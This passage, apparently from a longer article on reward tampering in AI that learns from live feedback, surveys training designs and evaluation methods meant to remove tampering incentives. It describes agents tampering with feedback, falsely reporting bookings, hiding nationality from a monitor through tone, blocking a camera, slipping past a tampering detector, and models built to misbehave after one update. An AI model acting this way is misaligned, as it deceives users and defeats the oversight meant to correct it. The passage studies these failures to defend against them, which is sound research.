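| Recommender trained on engagement | Yes, if it learns during use | Through the choice of content | Depends on the company | From one click to long-term use | Shown only in simulation |
| Companion tuned for retention | Yes, if it learns during use | Yes | Depends on the company | Days or weeks | Depends on the product |

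## Which training designs remove the incentive, and at what cost?

Cursor dealt with Composer's broken tool calls by counting them as failures, and OpenAI promised new tests for sycophancy. Both responses depended on someone noticing the problem. Researchers have proposed training designs that remove the incentive to tamper, even when nobody can recognise the tampering. Most break one of the five conditions, and all lose something that makes live feedback useful.

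### Judging plans by today's reward function

An agent that plans to change its reward function gains because the new function will score what it does next. Everitt and colleagues analyse a design that removes this gain, *current-reward-function optimisation*, which goes back to a 2007 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. When the agent makes a plan at time k, it scores every future state with the reward function it has at that moment. The total it tries to maximise changes from

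Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ) to Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ),

where both sums cover the steps after k. Changing the parameters later can't directly raise the second total, so tampering with the function brings no return.

The design has two versions, which behave differently on the rocks-and-diamonds board. In both, the agent starts with a reward function that wrongly rewards rocks, and the user will correct the function if the agent passes her square. One version anticipates the correction and avoids her, because it would stop collecting rocks afterward. The other plans as if it will always follow its current reward function. It has no reason to avoid the user or touch the parameter squares, so it accepts the correction and collects diamonds.

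The second version can waste effort, for instance by pushing rocks into the goal area that it later has to remove. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. Its guarantee assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that the reward depends only on the state of the world. The first assumption would fail if other people could read the function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it would cooperate.

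A chat user's standards don't fit the first assumption, because they affect what she writes and does. The original Bob's standards would also be hard to use in practice. By those standards, three conspiracy theories would earn −300 instead of +100, so the system would never show him any, but the converted Bob can't give ratings as his former self. A reward model trained on his old ratings could stand in for the original Bob, but only until the company retrained it on his new ones. A company that never retrained it would also miss every change of mind that Bob had good reasons for.

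The design does not prevent input tampering. An assistant that falsely reports a booking gives the reward function false information without changing the function itself. Everitt and colleagues consider basing the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world, so that an assistant would earn nothing for a booking it believed had failed. This works only if the reward function interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

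### Learning a reward that the agent can't influence

A reward-learning process takes an agent's history, meaning everything it has done and observed, and assigns probabilities to the possible reward functions. Armstrong and colleagues call the process uninfluenceable if there is a rule η such that

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

for every reward function R and every complete history h. The sum covers all the possible environments μ. The learning process is ρ, and ξ stands for the agent's initial beliefs about which environment it is in. On the right, the first factor gives the correct reward function in each environment, and the second gives the probability of that environment after what the agent has seen. The agent can affect its history and so learn more about its environment, but it can't change which reward function is correct there.

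If the child choosing a career knows that both parents will give the same answer, asking either one reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, no suitable η exists, because when the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", η would have to make banking correct to match the mother's answer and medicine correct to match the father's. The process still isn't riggable, because banking has a 50% chance whichever parent the child asks.

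Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any such process uninfluenceable by basing the reward on a counterfactual. Suppose an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function someone writes on a piece of paper in an hour's time. The agent can write on the paper itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward function the person would have written had nobody switched the agent on, it gains nothing by forging the paper.

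A test of this design used the gridworld with the two coin tosses and defined the correct career as the one the mother would name. The ordinary agent asked the father, who was closer, and valued its plan at 5.2. Because the parents disagreed half the time, its true average was 2.45. The agent with the altered question walked further to ask the mother and averaged 5.0.

For a chatbot, the equivalent question is how a user would have rated a reply if she had never used the assistant, which nobody can observe. A company could approximate it by asking people who haven't used the assistant, which is close to going back to paid raters. This would protect the ratings from a slow change in users' standards, although a persuasive answer could still mislead a newcomer. But the company would lose the user's own knowledge of what she wanted, which is much of the reason for collecting her reactions.

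An alternative is to treat ratings as evidence about a fixed intended reward. Designers have to specify in advance how the ratings relate to that reward, including when the agent has tampered with the ratings. If they specify this wrongly, the agent may dismiss a real correction as uninformative. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent with a reason to learn about someone's wishes might interrogate that person, and that both approaches can require a lot of computation.

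### Feedback on an action the agent didn't take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) start from a problem much like that of a live chatbot. A personal assistant regularly asks its user how satisfied she is, and it may learn to make her easier to satisfy. In their remedy, the agent chooses two actions independently at each step. It carries out one and submits the other, called the query, to an overseer. The overseer scores the query for its long-term value, and training changes only how likely the agent is to choose the query.

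A made-up case shows why this helps. An agent can either work, which deserves a score of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to any score the overseer gives at that step. The agent currently chooses each option half the time.

| Action that training scores | Average score in ordinary training | Average score with a separate query |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 6 |
| Tamper | 10 | 5 |

In ordinary training, only tampering gets the extra 10. With a separate query, both kinds of query get it half the time, which adds 5 to each average, so working stays ahead by 1. The mathematics is the same for the usual policy update. If δ is the true score of query k, c is the corruption and π(k) is the probability of choosing k, the average update is

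E[(δ + c)∇log π(k)] = E[δ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)].

The last factor is always zero, so the corruption drops out on average. The factors separate only because the agent chooses the query independently of the action that causes the corruption. The method therefore breaks the link between an action and its reward, even when the reward is immediate.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated 3D room where agents collect apples. The simulation stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

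| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward, which the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row suggests that agents disturb the blocks in about 6% of episodes even when they have nothing to gain. Switching to long-term approval and optimising one step at a time produced most of the improvement, cutting tampering from 78% to 18%. These agents no longer looked for chances to tamper, but still tampered when they came across the blocks. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. In a second version of the method, based on Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

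The detector stopped 98% of episodes when the researchers tested it on a tampering agent it hadn't seen before. But an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered without being stopped in 46% of episodes. Williams and colleagues' booking model learned a similar way to evade its judge.

These results come from limited experiments. Uesato and colleagues averaged two training runs for most methods, and they took the approval from a network that had already learned the task from the true reward. The agents also trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could score.

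The proof assumes that tampering changes the score of every query by the same amount. Putting a user in a good mood might come close to this, but arguing that missing dates are her problem does not, because it mainly raises the scores of code that ignores them. Uesato and colleagues think the assumption is too strong for many real settings, although their method also worked in a simulation that didn't strictly satisfy it. Another difficulty with chatbots is that the user has to read the query to judge it, and the query itself may mislead her.

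Decoupled approval would also be expensive for a product. A coding assistant can learn from whether a programmer accepts a suggestion, what she writes next and whether the code runs, but these signals only concern the suggestion she received. Decoupled approval would require her to judge a second suggestion that she never used and imagine what would have followed. Few users rate even the answers they get, so a company would probably have to pay people to make these judgments.

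### Training one step at a time with a far-sighted overseer

Myopic training removes the reward for making users dependent, but it also removes the reward for teaching them something tedious and useful. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep the second without the first. MONA stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The policy chooses each action a in state s to maximise

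r(s, a) + A(s, a),

where r is the immediate reward and A is an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. Later rewards don't count, so the agent gets credit for long-term value only where the overseer can foresee it.

Suppose an assistant could teach a user to judge tone or tell her that she has a poor ear for it, and either would lower her next rating by 0.05. The overseer expects the lesson to help and gives it +0.10, for a total of +0.05. The overseer recognises that the remark would make her dependent and gives it −0.10, for a total of −0.15. Ordinary training over ten later ratings would have rewarded both.

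Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks in which ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating over several steps. In the first, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. The researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. An automatic judge scored whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem. The researchers ran each method ten times with identical feedback. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did much better on hidden tests.

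In the second task, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained in the ordinary way learned to signal nationality through tone, describing the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and critically for an English one. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models trained with MONA scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing an applicant's nationality didn't affect the models' decisions.

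The third task was a gridworld in which a camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering a hole. Agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box so that they could score with both, while the MONA agent pushed in a single box as intended. Crediting the agent over more steps made it more likely to block the camera, but when the overseer's forecasts were poor, the agent needed credit over more steps to do the task at all.

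The protection depends on how the overseer makes the forecast. In a variation of the loan task, the researchers ran a frozen copy of the decision-making model and used its actual result as the approval. The trained model again hid nationality in its tone, because the frozen copy responded to that signal. Using real outcomes as approval brought the incentive back, even though training still credited only one step.

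MONA has no effect on cheating that takes one step, such as a flattering answer that earns its rating immediately. Most of the cheating found in experiments on chatbots is of this kind. The model also has an incentive to make the overseer think an action will turn out well, so an overseer who mistook the remark about tone for good advice would reward it. If the company then chose between checkpoints by A/B test, the test could again select for slow influence. Rotating users between versions might prevent that, but this failed in Krueger and colleagues' news simulation.

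The main drawback of MONA is that the model can't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players thought was a blunder until it helped win the game. MONA would probably have discouraged that move. MONA also needs a person or another model to judge steps that ordinary training could score by their results.

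Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems because they think these systems can still do only limited harm and developers can watch for cheating instead. No paper on these designs reports a commercial product that uses one. Some live systems, such as Cursor Tab, share MONA's short optimization horizon but have no overseer who forecasts long-term effects.

### Does it help to wait for the consequences?

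Another approach is to ask people to rate an answer once they know how things turned out. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoid the wait by showing evaluators a simulated future before they rate the answer. In three tasks where an AI advised people, and in experiments with human participants, their method served users' interests significantly better than training on immediate feedback, while satisfaction stayed high. They also found some evidence that the improvement carried over between tasks. They expect a simple simulation to be inadequate where consequences unfold in several stages.

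The effect of waiting depends on what the assistant did. The table gives the likely ratings in four cases.

| What the assistant does | Rating at once | Rating a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a failed booking succeeded | High | Low, because the user had no room |
| Talks her out of the trip to hide the failure | High | High, because she never finds out |
| Makes her dependent on its advice | Slightly lower | Higher |
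| Teaches her a tedious but useful skill | Slightly lower | Higher |

Waiting corrects the first case but not the second. It rewards both the third and the fourth, which look the same in a rating. Rewarding long-term satisfaction therefore reduces the gain from lies that are later discovered, but increases the gain from lasting influence.

Simulated hindsight avoids part of this problem. The real Bob would approve of his conversion, but an evaluator who reads about it can still judge it by standards that it hasn't changed. A model trained this way also has no incentive to influence users in ways the simulation leaves out. But it could learn to exploit the simulation's mistakes, for example if simulated users discover false bookings more often than bad advice.

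Farquhar and colleagues object to feedback based on outcomes because of the results of their loan task. They recommend forecasts instead, with separate methods for catching one-step cheating such as flattery. They are mainly concerned about future models that can carry out plans people don't understand. The best-documented problems in current assistants are flattery and false claims, and the case for hindsight is stronger for those problems.

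Training on facts checked later is probably safer than training on opinions collected later. An assistant has much less influence over whether a hotel has a reservation, or whether code still runs after a month, than over how satisfied a user says she is. But both kinds of feedback are slow, and feedback that took a month would apply to a version of Composer that Cursor had long since replaced. Simulation avoids the delay, but it needs more computing and a believable model of what users will do.

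### Testing a model that keeps changing

Whatever design a company uses, it still has to check what the model has learned. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant that learns continuously from its users. Some users object when it refuses a request, and most of them turn out to have legitimate reasons. If training rewards user satisfaction, the assistant gradually refuses less. After six months, the results of its original safety test no longer apply, even though nobody has attacked it.

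In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that even a perfect test of a model's present behaviour can't guarantee its behaviour after the next update. The proof covers *black-box* tests, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Two models can answer every question identically but have different weights, so the same update can change them in different ways.

Two models can give the same output for every input and still respond differently to the same training step, so tests of their original outputs cannot reveal the difference. For example, suppose each model multiplies its input by two weights, which are 1 and 1 in the first model and 10 and 0.1 in the second. Both return their input unchanged. Each model then takes one gradient step toward an output of 1.2 for an input of 1, with a learning rate of 0.1 and half the squared error as the loss. In the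 first model, both weights become 1.02 and the output rises to about 1.04. In the second, the small weight rises from 0.1 to about 0.3, the large one barely changes, and the output rises to about 3.00.

The proof uses the same idea on a larger scale. For any harmless set of training data, there is a model that passes every black-box test but then produces a forbidden answer after one update on that data. The number of forbidden answers a model can hide this way grows with its number of spare parameters.

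Bakman and colleagues then built language models with this property. During training, they rewarded each model for behaving well before any update and badly after a single training step on unrelated, harmless data. The finished models passed standard tests of privacy, safety and honesty, but after one such step they could reveal private information, answer dangerous requests or behave dishonestly.

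Because the researchers trained these models to fail, the experiments don't show how often ordinary training would produce such a model. The proof also fits the hidden weights to a particular set of update data, and a company's next batch of user reactions may be quite different. The result is still a good reason to test a model after each update rather than rely on an earlier test. Cursor tests Composer this way before each release. OpenClaw-RL updates while it answers requests, which leaves much less opportunity for such testing.

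A check before each release can catch a change that has already happened and shows up in the test questions, but it can miss a slow decline. Suppose each update lowers the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests by 0.2 percentage points, too little for the test to detect. If the company compares each checkpoint only with the one before, a month of updates every five hours could lower the rate by about 29 points without any check failing. Comparing every checkpoint with a fixed original would catch this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests a similar rule, under which a model that drifts too far from its tested state must be tested again.

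Even that comparison would miss some problems. A model that misbehaves only with vulnerable users will pass if nothing in the test questions suggests that the user is vulnerable, as Williams and colleagues found. Tests of a model's answers also don't measure how months of reading those answers have affected users. And if a company keeps training a model until it passes, the model may learn to pass the tests while still misbehaving elsewhere.

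Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system develops over time. A developer would let it learn through a long series of interactions in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with simulated users. At intervals, the developer would pause the learning and measure what the system can do and how it tends to behave. Many such runs would show how different experiences change the system. Data from these runs would also be used to train a second system to forecast how a released copy will change, and to warn when its forecasts become uncertain.

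For an assistant that learns from ratings, a sandbox with simulated users could reveal whether months of approval from lonely or gullible users make it more manipulative. But if the simulated users don't become dependent in the way that real people do, the assistant can't learn to exploit their dependence, and the sandbox won't show whether it would learn to do so with real users.

Pacchiardi and colleagues identify two further obstacles. Small differences in early experience might grow until forecasting becomes impossible, as with the weather. A system might also settle into any of several lasting patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in the sandbox. One clear demonstration, such as two nearly identical runs that end very differently, would show that a system has one of these problems, but showing that it has neither is much harder. They recommend finding out how common these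 problems are, starting with today's memory systems, and designing future systems to be more predictable.

Other suggested measures include limiting when a system may learn and adding automatic stops that pause its learning or restore an earlier version. These measures would slow the improvement that companies want from live feedback. Restoring an earlier version also wouldn't undo the system's effect on its users. If the withdrawn version had lowered their standards, they would go on rewarding the same behaviour in their ratings when training resumed.
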